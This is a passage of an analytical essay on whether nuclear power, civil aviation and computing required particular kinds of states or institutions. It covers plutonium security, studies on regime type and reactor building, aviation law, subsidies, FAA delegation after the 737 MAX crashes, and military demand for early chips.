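### Plutonium and civil liberties

In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power worried about the guards it would need rather than the people who would manage it. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. The plutonium is hard to steal while it stays in the used fuel, because the radiation would kill anyone who handled the fuel without heavy shielding. A chemical process called *reprocessing* separates the plutonium from the fuel, and a few kilograms of separated plutonium are enough for a bomb. At the time, many experts expected uranium to run short, and the industry planned to reprocess used fuel on a large scale and ship the plutonium to reactors as new fuel.

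In his 1975 article *Policing Plutonium*, on which Winner drew, the lawyer Russell Ayres argued that more plutonium in circulation would mean a greater chance of theft by terrorists or criminals. To prevent it, the government might vet workers, tap telephones and plant informers, and its surveillance would extend beyond the industry because anyone could be a thief. If somebody did steal enough plutonium for a bomb, Ayres thought, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to find it would be overwhelming. Courts and legislatures that had protected people's rights while the danger was hypothetical would let them be overridden once it was real. Denis Hayes went furthest, suggesting that a country could rely safely on nuclear power only under totalitarian rule. Winner was more careful, and expected demands for such security measures to seem more and more reasonable once the plutonium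 existed.

The first step of the argument did not hold in the United States. Prospectors found more uranium, and utilities built far fewer reactors, than planners had expected. President Ford turned against commercial reprocessing in 1976 because other countries might use the same methods to make bombs, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then no company wanted to pay for a plant. American reactors kept using fresh uranium and the plutonium stayed in the used fuel, so the country kept nuclear power and avoided most of the problem through its choice of fuel. That choice is not permanent. In 2025 the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for surplus weapons plutonium to use in reactor fuel.

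Other democracies went ahead. France, West Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Japan all used recycled plutonium in commercial reactors, and Britain separated about 140 tonnes of plutonium and put most of it in storage. None of these countries became totalitarian. France is the strongest counterexample to Hayes's claim, since it gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and roughly a tenth of that from recycled plutonium.

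Ayres's milder predictions were more accurate. In 1976 Parliament gave Britain's atomic energy police wider powers to carry guns and to pursue suspected thieves of nuclear material beyond the sites they guarded. Around the same time, West German intelligence officers broke into the home of Klaus Traube, who ran a company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor, and hid a microphone. They suspected him of contact with terrorists. He lost his job, and the suspicion proved groundless. In France, Greenpeace campaigners stopped a lorry carrying plutonium in 2003 to show how exposed the shipments were. Later that year the government made a wide range of information about the security of nuclear materials a defence secret.

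These were real losses of liberty, but they were far smaller than Hayes feared, and democratic institutions resisted some of them. The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the bugging of Traube in 1977, causing a national scandal. It is also hard to say how much of this policing was due to plutonium, because West Germany was fighting left-wing terrorists at the time and would have watched many people anyway. The worst part of Ayres's argument remains untested, because nobody is known to have stolen enough separated plutonium for a bomb from these civilian programmes.

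### Do dictatorships build more reactors?

Political scientists and economists have also asked which countries build nuclear power stations. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012) examined construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. Countries mostly built reactors because they needed more energy or wanted a more secure supply, and the study found no support for the idea that they did so to help a weapons programme. Democracy mattered in one respect, the response to major accidents. Accidents made countries much less likely to build, and the effect was strongest in democracies and in countries that had no nuclear power yet. This suggests that democracies and dictatorships differ most in their willingness to build reactors after a major accident.

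*Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) covered 166 countries from 1960 to 2017. It found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power, and that countries with at least one nuclear warhead were more likely to keep using it.

A year later Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, found no clear effect of democracy. They thought that earlier researchers had chosen their countries badly. Some had looked only at countries with reactors, and so could not tell what set those countries apart. Others had included every country they could, even those whose electricity grids were too small for a reactor. Brutschin and colleagues chose 79 countries that had a grid of more than one gigawatt by 2017 and had at some point shown interest in nuclear power. They then asked what made a country more likely to connect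 its first sizeable reactor in a given year between 1950 and 2018. Their main model is a logistic regression,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*X*,

where *p* is the chance of a first connection that year and *X* stands for the country's characteristics. Raising a characteristic by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of its coefficient. For democracy the coefficient was −0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

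They repeated the analysis using the year construction began, and again using a Cox regression, which models how long each country takes to get its first reactor. The table shows how the odds (for the Cox model, the yearly rate) change when a country is one standard deviation more democratic or its power market is one standard deviation more liberalised.

| Model | More democracy | More liberalised power market |
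|---|---|---|
| First grid connection, logistic | −3%, not significant | −56%, weakly significant |
| Start of construction, logistic | −28%, not significant | −56%, strongly significant |
| First grid connection, Cox | +12%, not significant | −28%, not significant |

Other characteristics mattered more. Fast growth in electricity demand raised the odds of a first connection more than tenfold, and heavy dependence on imported fuel roughly tripled them.

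The democracy results are too imprecise to prove that regime type makes no difference. In the first row, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from odds 43 per cent lower to odds 65 per cent higher. The study has thousands of observations, one per country per year, but only 30 countries in it connected a first sizeable reactor, so misclassifying even one country could affect the results. An appendix list puts Chile, which has never had a power reactor, among the builders and Finland among the countries without one. Another appendix table lists Finland correctly, so the error may not have affected the results.

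The effect of liberalised markets is larger but no more certain. It is plausible because a company that must compete on price cannot pass a cost overrun on to captive customers. But 25 of the 30 countries connected their first reactor before 1990, when hardly any had liberalised their power markets. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which countries failed to build afterwards, and those countries often also had slow demand growth.

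### Why the studies disagree

Brutschin and colleagues give two reasons why Neumann and colleagues may have found a link between nuclear power and autocracy that does not exist. First, the Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies in eastern Europe. Bulgaria and Hungary were dictatorships, but they may have got reactors because they were in the Soviet bloc, and leaving bloc membership out of the analysis would make dictatorship look like the cause. Second, many countries became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, when most countries suited to nuclear power had already built their first reactor.

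A made-up example shows how timing alone can mislead. Suppose 50 countries have no reactor, and one in ten builds one in the early period, regardless of its form of government. By the late period, many of the others have become democracies, and none builds a reactor.

| | Democracies that build | Other countries that build |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Late period | 0 of 35 | 0 of 10 |
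| Both periods together | 2 of 55 (3.6%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

The form of government made no difference in either period, but pooling the two would make autocracies appear twice as likely to build.

Both explanations are plausible, but Brutschin and colleagues did not fully test the one about the Soviet bloc. Their models include either bloc membership or the level of democracy, but not both. The models with democracy also include how closely a country's votes at the United Nations matched America's, which partly reflects bloc membership. A model with both bloc membership and democracy would show directly whether the link with autocracy disappears.

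Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, neither of them a democracy, both connected their first reactors to the grid in 2020, which gives Neumann and colleagues some support. But Belarus bought its reactors from Russia and the Emirates from South Korea, so Brutschin and colleagues can attribute both cases to the help of a willing supplier. Poland's planned reactors are a useful test because Poland is a democracy.

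Studies of how fast countries build reactors are no more consistent. Brutschin and colleagues cite one that found that democracies build faster and another that found that autocracies do. The form of government may well matter somewhat, but no study has found an effect that is both large and stable. At least 13 of the 30 countries that connected a first reactor to the grid were established democracies at the time.

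### Local power and construction costs

A democracy can concentrate power in the national government, as France does, or share it with regions that can obstruct national projects. The economist Andrew Benson thought this difference might matter more for nuclear power than whether a country is democratic. People near a power station bear most of the risk, while the electricity goes to everyone. Where regional governments are strong, those people already have an organisation that can oppose the station for them. California's Diablo Canyon station was practically complete in 1973 but did not enter commercial operation until 1985. Local campaigners and state officials had pressed for closer scrutiny of the earthquake risk, and the owner had to strengthen the station.

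Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, compared about 1,340 power plants of many kinds. In the most democratic countries, nuclear plants cost about 34 per cent more to build and took about 20 per cent longer when regional autonomy was one standard deviation higher. In less complete democracies, scoring +6 on a democracy scale from −10 to +10, nuclear costs hardly varied with autonomy. Dam costs followed the same pattern. The costs of oil and gas plants, which attract less local opposition, hardly varied with autonomy.

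These figures may be unreliable, because Benson had no direct measure of local opposition and some of the data were thin. The same model implies that coal plants in the most democratic countries take more than four times as long to build for each standard deviation increase in regional autonomy, which is hard to believe. Nearly all the coal plants with known construction times were in the United States or South Korea, so the result may reflect some other difference between those two countries.

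A later study, Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), had better data on reactor design and found a smaller effect. One standard deviation more decentralisation was associated with construction taking about 9.5 per cent longer, or eight months for a typical large reactor. The effect disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Decentralised countries may build reactors that are harder to finish in ways the data do not capture, or too few countries with different systems may have built the same model for the comparison to work. India also contradicts the theory, because it is a federal democracy that became much faster at building its own design of heavy-water reactor.

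Governments have also dealt differently with people living near proposed reactors. Benson draws on the political scientist Daniel Aldrich's comparison of France and Japan. The French government used police, compulsory purchase of land, surveillance and secrecy, and it got nearly all the sites it wanted. The Japanese government relied on persuasion and on generous payments to towns, farmers and fishermen. Close to half of its proposed sites failed, but once construction began, Japanese reactors took an average of 4.7 years to build, against 7.4 years worldwide. Paying people served the same purpose as forcing them, although it left Japan with fewer places to build.

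### Six conditions for nuclear power

Valentine and Sovacool (2010), in *The socio-political economy of nuclear power development in Japan and South Korea*, produced the best-known list of political conditions that favour nuclear power. They identified six in the early years of the two programmes:

- a state that guides economic development
- centralised energy policy
- campaigns that link new technology to national revival
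- technocratic ideology, or faith in government by technical experts
- the subordination of challenges to political authority
- low levels of civic activism

In 2010 Sovacool and Valentine presented these as factors that support nuclear power. The publisher's description of their later book, *The National Politics of Nuclear Power*, goes further and calls a revised list of six factors "necessary for embarking on nuclear power programs". The revised list keeps the interventionist state, central co-ordination, technocratic ideology and the subordination of opposition. It replaces the other two with national security and secrecy, and with "social peripheralisation", roughly placing burdens on communities at the margins of society. They found all six in the United States, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, South Korea, Canada, China and India.

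All eight countries built reactors. Checking only builders is a fair way to look for a counterexample, but finding none among eight proves little if nearly every country had the condition anyway. If, for example, nine in ten countries had had an interventionist government in the 1950s and 1960s, the chance that eight picked at random would all have one is 0.9 to the power of eight, or 43 per cent. To know whether the condition made a difference, Sovacool and Valentine would have had to look for it in countries that did not build reactors.

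The conditions are also loose enough that someone looking for them could find them in most countries. If the United States of the 1950s counts as subordinating opposition to political authority, it is hard to name a country that would not. Some of the conditions may result from the nuclear programme, since a government that starts to handle bomb material has new reasons for secrecy.

Switzerland would have been a harder test. It has a weak central government and frequent referendums, and its power companies, many of them owned by cantons and cities, connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid in 1969. It is doubtful that the country had a centrally co-ordinated energy system or placed the opposition under political authority. Indonesia under President Suharto had a powerful state, influential technocrats and little tolerance for protest. It planned reactors for decades and never built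 one, but it was also an oil exporter for most of that time. Brutschin and colleagues found that by the 1980s nearly all rich countries with fast-growing demand for electricity had nuclear power, and that the main exceptions were fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway, both democracies.

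## What laws and institutions did civil aviation need?

Almost every country has civil aviation, including dictatorships, democracies and countries too poor to build a nuclear reactor. Having so many cases to compare makes it easier to distinguish what flying requires from what a particular government preferred. Airlines faced legal and financial obstacles in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments helped remove all of them, but their methods differed.

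### Landowners and patents

Under an old maxim of the common law, whoever owned a piece of land also owned the air above it, all the way up. Taken literally, this meant an airline flying from New York to San Francisco needed permission from every landowner along the way. Congress dealt with the problem in 1926 by declaring a public right to fly through "navigable" airspace, which began at a minimum safe height set by regulators. They later set it at 500 feet for airliners in daytime.

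The U.S. Supreme Court considered the old maxim in *United States v. Causby* (1946). The Causby family kept chickens near an airport in North Carolina that the armed forces began using in 1942. Bombers came in to land 83 feet above the farm, and about 150 chickens died, many by flying into the walls in fright. The Court rejected the maxim because otherwise "every transcontinental flight would subject the operator to countless trespass suits". But the Causbys won, because the Court held that landowners still control the air just above their land and that the government had to pay for using it. Airlines had already been flying under the 1926 law for twenty years, although writers often present the case as the moment when landowners lost their rights to the sky.

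Britain chose a different rule in 1920. Parliament stopped landowners from suing over flights at a reasonable height, but in return made aircraft owners pay for any damage on the ground, even if nobody had been negligent. Aviation needed a rule that kept one landowner from blocking a route, but it could work with either country's version.

Patents caused a longer dispute in the United States. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, gives the standard account. The Wright brothers had patented a way to keep an aeroplane level by twisting its wings in opposite directions, and they claimed that the patent also covered other methods, including the hinged flaps used by their rival Glenn Curtiss. They sued him in 1909 and Orville, the surviving brother, won in 1914, but Curtiss then made a small change to his controls and the litigation had to start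 again. By early 1917 Wright-Martin, which had bought the Wright patent, was demanding $1,000 for each aircraft, and some manufacturers were reluctant to take military contracts in case it sued them.

When the United States entered the First World War, a government committee proposed that manufacturers share their patents. Wright-Martin resisted until Congress passed a law that would have let the government take the patents. Members of the resulting *patent pool* paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss's company and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Payments to each company stopped once it had received $2 million or its patent had expired. Members could use most of each other's remaining patents for free.

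Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that no patent blockade ever existed. On their account, officials invented it to persuade Congress, and the government, as the main buyer of aircraft, then threatened compulsory purchase to force down royalties. Katznelson and Howells also point out in *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014) that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing.

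A lawyer for a technology trade association replied in Patent Progress's *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), citing a December 1916 *New York Times* report in which Wright-Martin's president defended a minimum charge of $10,000 a year. The company wanted 5 per cent of each manufacturer's revenue, so any firm with sales below $200,000 would have had to pay more than 5 per cent. The report is good evidence that the demand was real and that small firms had reason to fear it, but it does not establish that the patent had held back American aviation. The United States was far behind Europe by 1917, but European governments had been buying thousands of warplanes while the US Army bought few.

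The patent pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department had it dissolved as a restraint on competition. American companies went on building aircraft without it. Manufacturers had needed a lawful way to use each other's inventions. The pool provided one quickly in wartime, but ordinary licences could serve the same purpose.

### Paying for flights that few people wanted

The early airlines could not survive on passenger fares. In 1926 they received $3 a pound for flying mail a thousand miles. According to a historian quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008), a 150-pound passenger would have had to pay $450 to bring in as much.

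The Post Office had flown the mail itself since 1918, after a brief trial by the Army, and had built a chain of landing fields, beacons and radio stations across the country. A 1925 law let the Post Office hire private airlines, which carried all the air mail by 1927. As Baltazar explains in *Airmail Comes of Age*, these contracts became the airlines' main source of income. Some airlines abused them. One sent masses of Christmas cards by air at nine cents each and collected 18 cents for carrying each one.

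In 1930 Congress changed how the government paid airlines to carry mail. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail and the Growth of the Airlines*, airlines now earned up to $1.25 a mile for providing space for mail, whether or not the space was full. Carrying more mail no longer brought in more money but carrying passengers did, so airlines bought larger aircraft with seats. The postmaster general, Walter Brown, also used new powers to steer 24 of the 27 airmail contracts to airlines controlled by three big holding companies. The cost of flying the mail fell from $1.10 a mile in 1929 to 54 cents in 1933, but small airlines complained that Brown had shut them out.

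President Roosevelt cancelled the airmail contracts in February 1934 and ordered the Army to fly the mail. Twelve people died in 66 crashes, the cost rose to $2.21 a mile, and private airlines had the work back within four months. This does not prove that the state cannot run an air service, because the Army had about ten days to prepare, few of its pilots had much experience of flying at night, and most of its aircraft lacked the right instruments. Post Office pilots, who also worked for the government, had no fatal accidents in 1922.

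Private airlines needed public money for much longer than Congress had intended. Goodrick (1949), in *Air Mail Subsidy of Commercial Aviation*, calculated that the main domestic airlines received $271 million for carrying mail between 1938 and 1948. He classed 55 per cent of that sum as subsidy, even after allowing the airlines a 12 per cent return on their capital. The federal government also ran the navigation beacons, forecast the weather and paid for most airport construction.

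Goodrick observed that no other major country had tried to rely on competing private airlines. Elsewhere, governments usually owned or closely controlled the national airline and paid its losses more directly. Mail contracts were therefore one of several ways to keep aircraft flying until enough people wanted to travel on them. Goodrick doubted that American airlines would ever cover their full costs, but the large ones stopped needing the mail subsidy during the 1950s.

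### Flying abroad

An accident on an international flight could fall under several countries' laws. If a Dutch airliner crashed in Belgium with a French passenger on board, the courts of the three countries might treat the family's claim differently. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set common rules for international flights. An airline had to compensate passengers for death or injury unless it could prove that it had taken all necessary precautions, but it normally owed no more than 125,000 gold francs a passenger, about $8,300 at mid-1930s exchange rates. Families no longer had to prove negligence, and airlines could insure themselves against a predictable maximum.

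Airlines later managed without this liability cap. It had never applied to domestic flights, and American airlines carried millions of passengers on those flights without a special federal limit. Japanese airlines gave up the cap on their international flights in 1992, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 abolished it for death and injury. An airline must now pay proven damages of up to about $200,000 a passenger whether or not it was at fault. It can avoid paying damages above that amount only by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

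Insurers can cover an ordinary crash because even a full airliner carries only a few hundred people, whereas nuclear liability caps deal with losses that could exceed what private insurers will cover. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came closer to that scale, and insurers withdrew much of their cover for war and terrorism. Congress then limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had, and the government sold the airlines new cover.

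Airlines also needed permission to enter other countries. The Paris Convention of 1919 recognised each state's sovereignty over its own airspace, so airlines and governments bargained for access route by route. Pan American Airways negotiated many of its own landing rights in Latin America. When governments met in Chicago in late 1944 to plan peacetime aviation, the United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out the traffic. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the airlines on the main routes.

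The governments that met at Chicago in 1944 did not agree on a general right to fly abroad. The Chicago Convention led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and committed its members to common technical standards, but a scheduled airline still needed permission from each country it served. Governments went on exchanging routes in pairs, often on the model of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, two years after its state airline began flying to New York. International airlines could therefore operate without a general right to fly abroad, as long as the states involved gave permission.

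### What countries share

Under the Chicago system, countries' approaches to aircraft safety became much more alike than their approaches to airline ownership and fares.

| | What nearly all countries share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the air | Common standards for signals, heights and right of way | National exceptions, which states should report to ICAO |
| Aircraft | Official approval of each design and each aircraft | Some states examine designs themselves, and others largely accept foreign approval |
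| Air traffic control | One controller at a time for each piece of controlled airspace | A government agency in the United States, a non-profit company in Canada, a part-private company in Britain |
| Accidents | An official investigation to prevent the next one | An independent agency or a branch of a ministry |
| Airlines | A safety licence | State ownership, private ownership or a mixture |
| Fares | No common rule | Government control or competition |

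This similarity does not prove that flying requires all the shared rules, because ICAO's members adopted them together. The case for a single controller is the strongest because there is also evidence of what happened without one. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where no controller was keeping them apart, and 128 people died. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and put it in charge of airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

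Conflicting instructions can be as dangerous as none. In 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, just before their automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. ICAO afterwards made clear that pilots must follow the automatic system when its instructions conflict with the controller's.

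Air traffic controllers do not have to work for the government. Airlines set up the first American centre for controlling traffic between airports, at Newark in 1935, and the federal government took it over the next year. Small aircraft still fly in quiet airspace with no controller, so flight itself does not require air traffic control. It becomes necessary when frequent, fast flights share the same airspace and people want them to be acceptably safe.

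### Free fares and a non-profit controller

The United States has tested whether airlines also need the government to set their fares. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what price. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and in the 1960s and 1970s they often charged about half as much as the regulated airlines over similar distances, with similar aircraft. Congress began to remove the board's controls in 1978, but left the FAA in charge of safety.

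Airlines could now cut fares by up to 70 per cent without permission, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 248 new routes by the end of that year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that the median fare fell by almost 40 per cent between 1980 and 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Deregulation does not explain the whole drop, because fares had already been falling as jets replaced propeller aircraft. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in the 1990s were between a fifth and a quarter lower than they would have been under continued regulation.

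The rate of fatal accidents also continued to fall. But many airlines failed, including Pan American in 1991, and some small towns kept their flights only because Congress subsidised them. Safe flying did not depend on regulated fares, though they had protected airlines and unprofitable routes, which some voters may well have valued.

In 1996 the Canadian government sold its air traffic control service for C$1.5 billion to Nav Canada, a company without shareholders whose board includes people chosen by airlines, unions and the government. Nav Canada borrows in its own name and charges airlines for its services, while a government department still regulates its safety. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed Canada and four other countries that had made similar changes, and found no sign that safety had got worse. Nav Canada's charges replaced a tax on air tickets and, according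 to the company, are lower than the tax was. They are a small part of a fare, so any effect on what passengers paid is hard to detect.

This arrangement left Nav Canada short of money in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic and the company lost much of its income. It raised its charges by nearly 30 per cent, just when airlines could least afford it. Funding from taxes can also be interrupted. During the American government shutdown of autumn 2025, controllers worked without pay, and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. Both countries need one controller for each piece of airspace, but neither has found a completely reliable way to fund the service.

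### When the manufacturer does the checking

Approving an aircraft is harder to separate from its manufacturer, because the engineers who designed the aircraft usually understand it best. The FAA must approve each new design, then certify that each finished aircraft matches it and is safe to fly. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, and in 2005 it expanded their role under Organization Designation Authorization. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own staff, who examine drawings, watch tests and decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The FAA supervises the unit and can keep any decision for itself.

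When a manufacturer's own employees check its designs on behalf of the FAA, the agency does not need to hire a specialist for every component, and the manufacturer does not have to wait while those specialists learn the design. But the employees depend for their pay and promotions on a company that wants approval on time.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the most serious test of this system. Its engines, larger than those of earlier 737s, changed how it handled in some steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

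The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had raised important concerns inside the company but had not kept the FAA adequately informed. The FAA already knew that loyalties were a problem. A settlement that took effect in 2016 had barred the two heads of these employees' unit from advocating for Boeing. In a later survey of the FAA's own certification staff, 54 per cent said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 per cent thought outside influence was affecting safety.

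The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, examined only Boeing's unit, so it does not establish how well delegation works at other manufacturers. Delegation was also not the only failure. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had met the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were flawed. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA itself, rather than a Boeing employee, decided to let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

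The crashes also damaged other countries' trust in American approval. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later, before the United States acted. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's original approval, but they carried out their own review before letting the redesigned aircraft return. A second regulator can catch what the first one missed if it has enough engineers to do its own analysis.

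Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA must approve each employee who does delegated certification work, and managers face penalties for pressuring those employees. The law could not by itself supply experienced engineers, and whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA offices overseeing manufacturers were still short of staff.

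In October 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, after years of delays. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it is the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. The MAX 10 has an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing. Airlines must fit protections against false readings to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

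In July 2026 the FAA also let Boeing resume certifying finished MAX and 787 aircraft, saying that its own inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production. It had taken this work back for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of production problems. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and government inspectors alternated weeks from September 2025 and reached similar findings. The trial suggests that Boeing can be trusted with routine inspections, although its staff knew that the government would do the same job the following week. It is much weaker evidence that Boeing can be trusted to judge new designs, where the danger may lie in something that only its engineers know.

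## Did computers and the internet need a particular kind of state or economy?

Military contracts supported American computer makers in the 1950s, much as air mail contracts had supported the early airlines. Some people conclude that computing needed a large state buyer, while others give more credit to open markets and a few helpful laws. In the 1990s, many politicians believed that computer networks accompanied free societies or would create them. The answers depend on whether the question is about inventing a technology or using it, because a country that could not have invented the internet may still adopt and improve it.

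### The Pentagon as first customer

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate artillery tables and completed in 1945. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in the American computer field before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 per cent of it in 1963.

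IBM's biggest military job was SAGE, which the Air Force built to track Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings to 23 centres, where computers displayed the aircraft on screens. Each centre had a second computer on standby. SAGE cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. By the time the Air Force finished it in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

But SAGE helped the computer industry a great deal. IBM earned more than $500 million from it and reused some of the technology in an airline booking system. The non-profit company that wrote the SAGE software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. The company deliberately did not match other employers' salary offers.

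Integrated circuits, which put a whole electronic circuit on one piece of silicon, also depended on government orders at first. Engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented them in 1958 and 1959, but the circuits cost too much for most buyers. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* gives yearly sales. The federal share of those sales includes both NASA and the military.

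| Year | All US sales | Sales to the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

NASA used 200,000 integrated circuits in its Apollo guidance computers, at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. By 1965 the Minuteman nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user. Spacecraft and missiles must be light and must not fail, so these customers would pay prices that a maker of office machines would not. Manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply as they produced more of them. Other customers, who had bought practically none in 1962, spent $197 million on them in 1968.

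Langlois (2019) argues in *Computers and Semiconductors* that military purchases of chips helped the industry much more than government research money did. Research contracts tended to go to established makers of vacuum tubes, while the military bought chips from any company that could deliver them, including new ones.

The government's role in computer networks lasted longer. In 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) connected the first computers on the ARPANET, a network for researchers. The ARPANET used *packet switching*, which cuts a message into small pieces, sends them separately and puts them back together at the other end. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) notes that the ideas behind packet switching arose independently in the 1960s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the RAND Corporation and Britain's National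 Physical Laboratory. All three relied heavily on public money, so this does not show that private companies would have had the same ideas as soon.

ARPA let researchers publish what they learned. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) credits this openness with creating a large group of users with shared standards, which gave the Internet Protocol an early lead over its rivals. The National Science Foundation later ran the main American network and encouraged companies to build their own. By 1995, the state had paid for more than twenty years of the internet's development. The foundation stopped paying for the network that year, and commercial carriers took over. Private companies brought the internet to most American homes.

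### Chips without missiles

J. Lyons and Company, a chain of British tea shops, built one of the first business computers, LEO. In 1951 it began using LEO to calculate the value of its bakeries' output. Its engineers based the machine on a computer at Cambridge University, to which Lyons had given £3,000. The company had no military contract, but it never sold computers on anything like IBM's scale.

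The personal computer also grew without a military buyer. In 1969 a Japanese calculator company asked Intel to design a set of specialised chips. Ted Hoff, the engineer in charge, thought the design too complicated and proposed a single programmable chip instead, which became the first microprocessor. Hobbyists bought a kit computer based on a later Intel chip in 1975. Two enthusiasts started Apple in a garage the next year, and its sales rose from $750,000 in 1977 to $983 million in 1983. But Intel used manufacturing methods from the years of missile and space contracts, so the industry still benefited from earlier military buying.

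Japan's chip industry is a better test. Langlois gives the share of integrated circuits that each kind of customer used in 1982.

| Use | United States | Japan | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Telecommunications | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| Industrial equipment | 11% | 17% | 25% |
| Military and aerospace | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Consumer goods | 11% | 51% | 25% |

Japanese companies had almost no military customers, yet they came to dominate memory chips, taking up to 71 per cent of the market for 64K chips and up to 98 per cent for the 4-megabit chips of about 1990. Buyers of calculators and televisions provided the large, steady demand that missile programmes had provided in America. The Japanese state also helped by imposing tariffs and quotas, keeping foreign companies from setting up factories, and buying chips through its telephone monopoly. Japanese companies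 had also started with licences for American inventions. Their success shows that a country can mass-produce and improve chips without a military buyer, but not that consumers would have paid for the first expensive ones, though perhaps they would have done so a few years later.

Public money could also be wasted. From the mid-1960s Britain, France and Germany subsidised their own computer makers to hold off IBM, and the British and French governments encouraged mergers to create national champions. These companies could not compete with the Americans. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, conclude that no single policy or industrial structure is best at all times and in all circumstances.

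### The patents AT&T had to share

American chip companies also benefited from unusually easy access to the transistor. Scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, had invented it in 1947. AT&T sold cheap licences, held conferences and invited other companies to see how it made transistors. It began sharing the technology several years before 1956, when it signed a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement of a government lawsuit, although Langlois thinks it shared the technology mainly because it had just signed the decree.

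The lawsuit itself, which the government had filed in 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric, may have encouraged AT&T to be generous. AT&T also had a commercial motive, because it wanted better transistors for its telephone exchanges and, according to one of its vice presidents, knew that it "couldn't make all the technical contributions" itself.

The 1956 decree required AT&T to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked. AT&T had previously charged licensees between 1 and 6 per cent of their sales. The decree also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications. AT&T kept Western Electric, partly because the Defense Department lobbied for it, arguing that national security depended on keeping the company whole.

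Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with the patents. When an inventor builds on an earlier patent, the new patent has to cite it, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. The economists took 4,533 AT&T patents from before the lawsuit and matched them with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each match came from the same year and technical field and had received the same number of citations up to 1949. They then estimated

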